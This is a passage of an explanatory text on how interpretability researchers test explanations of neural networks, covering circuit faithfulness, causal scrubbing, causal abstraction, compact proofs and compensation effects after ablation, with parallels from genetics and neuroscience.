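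The circuits did not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In that test, researchers replace the value of each part outside the circuit with its value on a randomly chosen input, instead of with an average as in mean ablation. They also swap activations within the circuit that, according to the explanation, mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues found the random replacement alone much harder to pass than mean ablation, and their circuits passed the swapping test on only some tasks.

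They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since an unusual state should harm performance much more often than help it. But they also rescaled each circuit's output after the search to improve its probabilities, and were not sure this was justified in general. The approach also relies on sparse networks, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

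### When a worse circuit gets the higher score

Even if unusual states usually lower scores, they may lower a good circuit's score more than a bad one's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this happens by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits on 14 tasks. Four tasks, including indirect object identification, used circuits that researchers had found in trained language models. The other ten used small networks built around known circuits.

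They calculated faithfulness from the KL divergence on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network when the parts of the network outside it were given resampled values. For one task, they counted correct answers instead. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on this measure.

They first made circuits by swapping some parts of a known circuit for parts outside it, which produced some misranked pairs on every task. They then ran four automatic search methods and compared the circuits that each one found. The shares of misranked pairs were:

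| Replacement used for faithfulness | Circuits in trained language models | Circuits in networks built around known circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

A score unrelated to the truth would misrank about half of all pairs. When the edited circuits were tested on completing a range of years, zero ablation misranked 53 per cent of pairs.

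Many of the misranked pairs were nearly equal. For the circuits that the search methods found in trained language models, the average loss under resampling was between 0.9 and 2 percentage points, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three sets of resampled values, so one percentage point corresponds to three answers out of 300 on most of these tasks. Some disagreement is also natural, because KL divergence depends on every probability, while the second measure depends only on the chosen answer. But neither reason explains why the share of misranked pairs more than doubled under zero ablation, since the circuits and the second measure stayed the same. Larger losses also became more common. Among the edited circuits in trained language models, 12 per cent of misranked pairs under resampling involved a loss of at least five points, compared with 65 per cent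 under zero ablation.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards resampling because the second measure also relies on it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers on that measure without using the same mechanism. Their results concern which circuit better reproduces the behaviour and do not settle which is the true mechanism.

To test whether the replaced signals caused the wrong rankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 random selections for each pair, so a few might have worked by luck, although requiring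 success on the second set of prompts makes this less likely. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit could not compute itself, so they do not propose restoration as a new way of scoring circuits.

Calculating several scores from the same runs only partly protects against choosing the worse circuit. Geng and colleagues also tried the logit difference and a similar score based on probabilities. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits that the search methods had found in trained language models, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher. A researcher choosing between two circuits of equal size learns more by repeating the test with a different replacement, and should not give much weight to a small difference in faithfulness.

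## Testing a complete explanation of a network's behaviour

Faithfulness scores usually depend only on a network's output, so researchers need another test for their claims about what each part of a circuit computes. That test should be likely to fail if a claim is wrong.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a way to test a complete explanation of a network's behaviour. Researchers first write their explanation as a graph, in which each node is a simple calculation and the arrows show which results feed into which. They then match each node to a part of the network.

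Suppose a small network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Its parts A, B and C feed into D, which gives the answer. According to the explanation, A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C doesn't matter. If so, any two inputs whose first number is greater than 3 should give interchangeable activations of A. The algorithm makes every replacement of this kind that the explanation allows, working backwards from the output:

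1. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
2. For D, pick a random input that gives the same result at D according to the explanation.
3. For each part that feeds into D, pick another random input that agrees with D's input on what that part supposedly computes. For a part that supposedly doesn't matter, pick any input.
4. Continue in this way back to the network's inputs. Then run the network forwards with the replaced activations, and compare its answer with the right answer for the reference input.

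| Part | Claimed role | What the new input must match | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Is either number greater than 3? | Yes, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | Is the first number greater than 3? | Yes, as for (8, 0, 4) | (6, 1, 9) |
| B | Is the second number greater than 3? | No, as for (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 5) |
| C | None | Nothing | (1, 9, 2) |

D now receives activations from three different inputs, none of them the reference input, but it should still output yes. Suppose A in fact responds only to numbers above 7. It would respond to the 8 in (8, 0, 4) but not to the 6 in (6, 1, 9), so D would wrongly output no. The algorithm also replaces the second and third numbers that A receives, because A supposedly uses only the first.

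Hempel's physicist had to assume that no other magnet was affecting her experiment. Causal scrubbing tests the corresponding assumption as part of the claim. An explanation that leaves out C implies that C carries no relevant information, and the algorithm checks this by giving C a random input.

Researchers repeat the procedure for many reference inputs and calculate the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. They then compare this scrubbed loss with the loss of the intact network and with a random loss, which they get by shuffling the right answers among the inputs:

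loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − model loss)

If the model's loss is 0.10, the random loss is 0.70 and the scrubbed loss is 0.16, then the explanation recovers 0.54/0.60, or 90 per cent, of the difference between the random loss and the model's loss. This score can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero, so it isn't literally the share of the behaviour that the researchers have explained.

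### Balanced brackets

The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. For example, (()()) is balanced and )( is not. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classified 99.99 per cent of random sequences correctly. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed the network made two checks. They thought two heads compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checked that no stretch at the end of the sequence had more opening than closing brackets.

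This explanation recovered 88 per cent of the loss. But the researchers had noticed that the first two heads also reacted to sequences that start with a closing bracket, even if the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. When they added this to the explanation, the score rose to 93 per cent. They could not have learned from the first score alone that something so specific was missing.

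Redwood Research then added detail to the explanation by stating how the heads get their information. It reported a score of 88 per cent with details for the first two heads, 84 per cent with details for the third, and 72 per cent with both sets of details. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more opportunities to fail. The full version combined activations from up to 51 inputs. The third head checks every position for a problem, so one false alarm among 40 replacements can make it reject a balanced sequence.

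The explanation scored 72 per cent, but the scrubbed loss of 1.22 was worse than the loss from ignoring the brackets altogether. About 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of only 0.57. The random loss was 4.30 because the network is very confident, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The explanation's score would be negative if it were measured from 0.57 instead of 4.30. The explanation had still captured something, since the scrubbed network was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced".

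### Continuing a repeated sequence

The researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads in a language model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They used web passages that ended in tokens after which induction often helps predict the next token.

An attention head uses three lists of numbers: queries, keys and values. It compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions and copies the values from those that match. On the standard account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come from the head that attends to the previous token. A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, reports that when these claims were tested separately, the one about values recovered 90 per cent of the loss, the one about keys 79 per cent, and the one about queries 51 per cent. Tested together, they recovered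 only 35 per cent.

The researchers then revised the explanation several times:

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads at the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact when forming queries and keys | 91% |
| Instead treats three of these heads, when forming queries, as if they looked only at the current token | 86% |

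The second revision allows the induction heads to look for a longer match, so that they respond more strongly when two tokens in a row have occurred before. For the last two revisions, the researchers had evidence besides the low scores: they had examined the attention patterns of the first-layer heads and found that three of them mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. A copy provides the same information as the token itself, so the last explanation can treat these heads as if they attended only to the current position. The researchers preferred this explanation to the one that scored 91 per cent because the latter got its higher score partly by making fewer claims.

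These percentages are not comparable with those for brackets. Here 0 per cent is the model's loss when its induction heads received a different text (0.213), and 100 per cent is its normal loss (0.160). The standard account's scrubbed loss was therefore about 0.194. If the researchers had used a random loss of, say, 5 as the baseline, the same result would have counted as 99 per cent.

A low score doesn't show which claim was wrong, so the researchers had to vary one claim at a time to find out. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023), which also tests and refines hypotheses about induction heads, addresses this problem with a related method. Researchers state which paths through the network matter and remove the contributions of the rest. If the network's behaviour changes, they can trace the change to particular paths they had wrongly left out.

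### How a wrong explanation can pass

Causal scrubbing often ranks explanations correctly. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests it on a simple program that adds four digits one after another, using 24 explanations that each give a different order for the digits. The correct explanation had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the one that swapped only the first two digits, which makes no difference to any later step. The others had higher losses, which grew with the number of steps they got wrong.

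However, errors can cancel out in the average. In another example from the same post, a program should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1. The program mistakenly adds 2 to every total, so its average error is 2. Someone claims that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that number with the last number from a random list:

| Actual last number | Replacement | Error |
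|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is still 2 and the false explanation recovers 100 per cent of the loss. The replacement makes some answers worse and corrects others by accident. This can happen only if the program makes mistakes, since a perfect answer cannot be improved.

The investigators recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, which would expose the problem here. Comparing the scrubbed answers with the program's own would expose it too, because half the answers change by 2. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues defend using the average in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft by the Redwood team. They argue that an explanation of a network's performance shouldn't have to account for any noise in its output. But an average can also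 hide systematic mistakes, so it is safer to report both the average and the results for individual inputs.

Another objection is that the test shows only that an explanation is sufficient, not that everything in it is necessary. An explanation that includes the whole network allows no replacements that could change the output, so it scores 100 per cent without explaining anything. The researchers tried penalising explanations for their size, measured by how many dimensions of the residual stream the network uses according to the explanation. The explanation that includes everything then gets the largest penalty. But somebody has to decide how much extra loss to accept for a smaller explanation.

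Redwood Research also proposed letting an adversary add details to an explanation. If including another part of the network changes the score considerably, the original explanation left out something important. In indirect object identification, for example, leaving out the negative name movers can inflate the score, and the adversary would lower it by putting these heads back. This method would not help with the list of numbers, because putting the last number back leaves the average error at 2. The researchers also had no general way to combine two explanations that divide the network into different parts.

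Some false explanations pass the test because no available input separates them from the true one. If every available French text is about cooking, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a part that detects French from one that detects cooking. An explanation can also be true but vague. "This part sorts a list" passes whichever sorting method the part uses, even though two methods that agree on the test inputs may behave differently on others.

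The algorithm can also be too strict or too slow. It replaces an activation only with one from an input that matches exactly, so it can't test whether a part represents a quantity such as temperature by swapping 20 degrees for 20.1. It also visits each part once for every path from that part to the output, and an explanation with six layers of ten connected parts each has up to a million such paths.

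One author later wrote in a discussion below the post that they had been wrong to think scores such as 20 or 50 per cent had a clear meaning. The author suggested judging an explanation by whether people can use it, for example to find inputs on which the network fails. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after these experiments, partly because the explanations had scored so badly. Other researchers have used the method with more success on small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic.

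### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and checks whether the network still performs as well. In an interchange intervention, researchers swap in a different value and check whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts. Interchange interventions are central to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description of a system accurately represents a more detailed one. Scientists have also used the theory to analyse weather patterns, brains and epidemics.

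Suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and answers yes if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the results.

| | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input: A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| Second input: D E F F | No | Yes | No |
| First input with the second input's left result | No | No | Yes |

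Both inputs normally lead to the answer no, but the algorithm should answer yes when its left result is replaced with the one from the second input. Researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold the left result with those from the second input and check whether the network also answers yes. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

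Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, express many interpretability methods in these terms, including activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing. They also extend the theory to values that are spread across many neurons. For example, two neurons might hold the left result in the sum of their activations, while their difference holds something else. To change only the sum, a researcher converts the activations to new coordinates, makes the swap there and converts back:

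| | Neuron activations | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| First input | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Second input | (5, 4) | (9, 1) |
| First input with the second input's sum | (5.5, 3.5) | (9, 2) |

The conversion is an alignment map, and it must be reversible. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that in early work, researchers had to guess which alignments between algorithm and network to test, so they could miss a structure that was there. A later method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to maximize interchange intervention accuracy. The maps are usually linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, as in the example.

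### What happens when any mapping is allowed

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear, and a network might store some information in a more complicated form. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that does the same task. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

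1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second assumption means that each layer's activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input after a swap. By the third assumption, the map can then produce activations that make the network give the same answer. The map is then computing the algorithm, and the network only has to respond to the activations it receives. Schurz's proof about laws with exceptions similarly implies that almost every claim about A and B passes if it may rely on any further fact C.

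The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could find it with limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting. To see what happens in practice, they trained maps of different complexity and measured their accuracy on new examples.

The first test used a small network that does the task with two pairs, except that each item is a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the accuracy for the proposed algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. Researchers could take this to show where in the network the calculation happens. With complicated non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested a particular location. These maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even in a network with random, untrained connections.

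Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on indirect object identification. The algorithm they proposed first determines whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", and then picks the other name. Non-linear maps achieved 100 per cent accuracy in untrained models, which can't do the task at all. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, but the maps succeeded even when it didn't. A model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps became more accurate as the model got better at the task, and were nearly perfect only at the end of training.

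Some combinations failed. One algorithm for the first task copied the first item and did everything else in one step, and it stayed at about 50 per cent with every map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the necessary information but that the maps weren't powerful enough to use it.

Restricting the map to a linear one was meaningful in these experiments because it separated trained networks from untrained ones. But a linear map may miss a value that the network stores non-linearly, and a more flexible map may do a calculation that the network doesn't. Researchers who used simpler programs to read information out of activations faced the same choice for years and never agreed on how complicated those programs should be. A high accuracy is hard to interpret unless researchers report which maps they allowed and how well those maps do on an untrained network. Even then,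 several explanations may fit the same network.

### Compact proofs

All these tests use a sample of inputs and replacements, so an explanation might fail in a case that nobody tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses explanations to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value over all its inputs. The proof assumes that any part the explanation doesn't cover reduces accuracy as much as it could, like an ablation in which the researcher always chooses the worst replacement.

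Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLPs. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to. The transformer therefore usually outputs the largest number.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can simply try them all. This proves the network's exact accuracy without any explanation. The researchers found shorter proofs by using what they knew about the network:

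| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion |
| Use how the attention head combines numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵, or 34 million |
| Use the fuller explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹, or 2 million |

In the second proof, they showed that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, so they only had to check the simpler ones. In the third, they also used the way attention increases with the size of a number, which let them treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst case for that group.

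The guarantee gets weaker as the proof gets shorter because the explanation is only approximately true, and the proof has to allow for small effects that the explanation ignores but that could combine to cause mistakes. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore describe compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network, since an accurate explanation should give a strong guarantee and a simple one should give a short proof.

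A weak guarantee may result from poor mathematics as well as from a poor explanation. Without one trick for estimating sums, the third proof would have guaranteed an accuracy of only 35 per cent, even though the explanation and the network's actual accuracy of 99.9 per cent would have been the same. A strong guarantee doesn't establish the explanation either, because trying every input gives the strongest guarantee and explains nothing. Researchers learn most by using the same kind of proof to compare different explanations.

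The cost depends on v, the number of possible tokens, k, the length of the sequence, and d, the number of activations in the residual stream at each position. It grows roughly in proportion to:

- v^(k+1) × k × d for trying every input
- v³ × k² for the second proof
- v² × (k² + d) for the third.

Going from four numbers to five multiplies the computation by 80 for the first method but only by about 1.6 for the second. For the shorter proofs, a larger vocabulary is a bigger problem than a longer input. A language model may have 50,000 tokens instead of 64, which would multiply the computation by about 480 million for the second proof and about 600,000 for the third. These formulas also apply only to this simple design, so a model with MLPs and many layers would need new proofs.

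Gross and colleagues think the main obstacle is small errors that follow no known pattern. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 effects, each of which moves a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When the researchers simplified several of their network's tables of numbers separately before multiplying them, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that in a large network there is often no short explanation for why such errors mostly cancel out. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, which might work for larger models but would no longer guarantee their accuracy.

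## When the remaining parts compensate for the one removed

Ablating a part of a network shows how the network behaves without it, which can be a poor guide to what the part normally contributes. Suppose that parts A and B each send a signal of 5, and the output is the larger of the two:

output = max(A, B)

| Removed | Output | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
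| A and B | 0 | 5 |

Suppose parts A and B each send a signal of 5, and the output equals the larger signal. Removing either part leaves the output at 5, so a researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the entire output. If B's signal were 4 instead, removing A would lower the output by 1 and removing B would not change it. A would then seem to supply a fifth of the output and B none of it.

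A researcher can also make the opposite error and credit a part with a calculation it doesn't perform. Suppose part D produces the behaviour but works only if its total input is at least 8. It receives 5 from its own circuit and a constant 4 from part C. Setting C to zero leaves D with 5, so the behaviour disappears. The researcher may conclude that C performs a step of the calculation, though any other source of a constant 4 would work as well. Damage like this, outside the intervention's target, is called an off-target effect.

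### Gene knockouts in zebrafish

Geneticists had to tell these two errors apart when they studied egfl7, a zebrafish gene involved in forming blood vessels. Embryos injected with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that temporarily stops cells from making the gene's protein, had severe defects in their blood vessels. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) instead disabled the gene permanently by deleting four letters of its DNA. Fewer than 5 per cent of these mutants had bleeding in the brain. The researchers saw no other obvious defects, and the fish grew into fertile adults.

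Either the morpholino was causing harm unrelated to egfl7, or the mutants were compensating for the missing protein. To find out which, the researchers injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each carried one defective copy of the gene. A quarter of such offspring are mutants with two defective copies. If the harm were unrelated to egfl7, mutants should be damaged as often as their siblings and make up about 8 of 32 damaged embryos. Only 3 of the 32 were mutants, and at half the dose only 1 of 42 was. The morpholino therefore did most of its harm by suppressing egfl7.

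The researchers then compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a, which shares an important section with the egfl7 protein, differed significantly, and the mutants had over five times as much of it. Embryos injected with the morpholino did not show this increase. When the researchers gave such embryos extra RNA for Emilin3 or the related Emilin2, many more of them developed normal circulation.

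The mutants' cells seem to react to defective RNA from the damaged gene rather than to the lack of its protein. Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes another egfl7 mutant that makes no defective RNA, does not compensate, and develops poorly formed blood vessels. So whether a fish without the protein looks healthy can depend on how the researcher disabled the gene.

Compensation does not explain every difference between mutants and animals with suppressed genes. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace reports of compensation to a 1969 yeast study, but note that researchers have also blamed off-target effects for many of these differences. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of zebrafish research, compensation can appear in older fish but not in younger ones with the same mutation. Geneticists therefore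 have to repeat the morpholino test for each gene.

### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

The primate brain provides a close parallel to the case of two equal signals. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on techniques for disabling brain areas, reports that destroying either area disrupts these movements only briefly, while destroying both disrupts them persistently.

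Off-target effects also occur in the brain. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. In five of the rats, they then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb. These rats became much worse at the task. Yet rats could still do it 5 to 10 days after their motor cortex was destroyed.

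Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, discovered this by chance. He accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly. It had not practised in that time, so it was unlikely to have relearned the skill with another part of its brain.

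The team looked for the cause in zebra finches, because researchers know the brain circuits for their song in detail. An area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which is thought to control the song's timing. Five birds with Nif destroyed sang much as before when they started singing again two days later. Five others received the drug muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug's spread into HVC could not explain the change.

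The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where this succeeded, activity in HVC fell sharply and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally. Like part D in the example, HVC seems to have lost an input it needed to work, and then adjusted. In a simulation, a chain of neurons often stopped firing early when it lost such an input, and worked again once each neuron had adjusted its firing threshold.

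Otchy and colleagues conclude that temporary silencing made these areas seem to contribute more to the skills than they do. Healthy behaviour after permanent damage would not have shown this by itself, because the animals might have compensated, as the mutant fish did. But the recordings showed that HVC returned to its earlier pattern of activity, which suggests it could still produce the song without Nif.

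However, a bird's song can return to normal even if its brain does not fully return to its earlier state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, although some HVC activity was still abnormal.

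### Removing transistors one at a time

Removing one part at a time can mislead researchers even when they study a machine that does not adjust to damage. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

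Jonas and Kording found that removing any one of 1,565 transistors from a chip had no effect on the three games it ran, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. The remaining 385 were necessary for only one or two of the games. Jonas and Kording point out that it would be grossly misleading for a neuroscientist to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors". They belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, and a game fails without them if it happens to need that operation. The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would reveal more if the chip could perform a single operation over and over.

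### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2 small. When the circuit's name mover heads are removed, backup heads help supply the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

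To test whether this rise preserved the right answer, the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the rise in the backup heads' direct contribution, so other parts probably compensate too. Removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

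McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such self-repair in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70 per cent of the drop in the predicted token's logit, so removing a layer that had contributed 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

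A later attention layer contributed more, and MLPs near the output, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But this model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

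### What causes self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and measured

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the prediction improved when the researchers removed a useful head.

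They attributed possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss even though no other part has responded. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that normally counteract a head's contribution and do so less when the head is removed. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

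*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such opposition is common in normal operation. The paper compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally large, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer therefore also removes the need for some of this correction. But the researchers did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

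In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether compensating parts switch on after an ablation or respond in proportion to it. They asked four language models whether statements were true and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied the activations of these core neurons along a scale where λ = 1 is the normal activation, λ = −1 is the activation for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between them.

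Ordinary ablations are also points on this scale. If a core neuron's activation is 8 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, then λ = 0 is an activation of 5. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to λ = −1.67, so zero ablation not only removes the signal but also pushes the model towards the answer "false" more strongly than the false statement itself does.

They found that the contribution of most later parts roughly follows a straight line:

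contribution = own + γλ

"Own" is the part's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact network and +1 once the core's signal is gone. γ is the same in both cases, although the change of sign makes the part seem to have switched from opposing the answer to supporting it.

Of the 81 later parts that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. γ was negative in 52 of these, so they compensated when the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two further values with a typical error of 9 per cent of each part's range. A part that suddenly switched on would not fit a line so well. The researchers conclude that ablation reveals opposition that was already there.

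Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail. But in their measurements the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and contributed more with each name mover removed, which is compatible with a proportional response. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit followed a line. In the four larger models, they chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the proportion that compensates may be different elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text, so the causes may differ between tasks.

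### Removing several parts together

If parts can replace each other, researchers can remove them in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For a network of 1,000 parts, with one second per test:

| Parts removed together | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 5.8 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 5.3 years |

Testing every pair would also miss a function that three parts can each perform alone.

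Gong and colleagues avoid most of these tests by starting from a set of parts already known to be important. They measure the effect of removing each other part, first with the known set in place and then without it, and look for parts whose removal has a larger effect the second time. In the earlier example with signals of 5 and 4, removing B has no effect while A is present but has an effect of 4 once A is gone. Removing an idle part has no effect in either case. The researchers proved that measurements of individual parts in the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup from an idle part. Their method takes about 2,000 runs for 1,000 parts.

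In the circuit for indirect object identification, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact network scored 67 per cent. When the researchers started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 40 per cent, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged network. It worked less well on other circuits. Across 12 tests, the average correlation between its ranking and the measured self-repair was 0.12.

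Removing more parts also makes off-target effects more likely. The researchers therefore checked how much their removals changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, because a removal that also disrupts those predictions may have damaged more than the circuit.

### Direct effects, gradual changes and recovery

The total effect of an ablation includes every change it causes in later parts. To measure the direct effect, researchers hold those later parts at their normal values so that the parts cannot compensate. Comparing the two effects reveals self-repair, but relying on direct effects alone would lead researchers to dismiss early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that these layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work mainly through later layers. The method also fails when the output is the larger of two equal signals, A and B. If both are 5, removing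 A while holding B at 5 still leaves an output of 5, because B never had to change.

Varying a part's strength can help show whether it affects the output. If a researcher raises A from 5 to 6, the output rises to 6, so A can affect it. Gradual changes also show whether other parts respond proportionally or only past some threshold. However, each strength requires another run, and the network may behave differently outside its normal range. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses stopped being linear when they set λ below −1.

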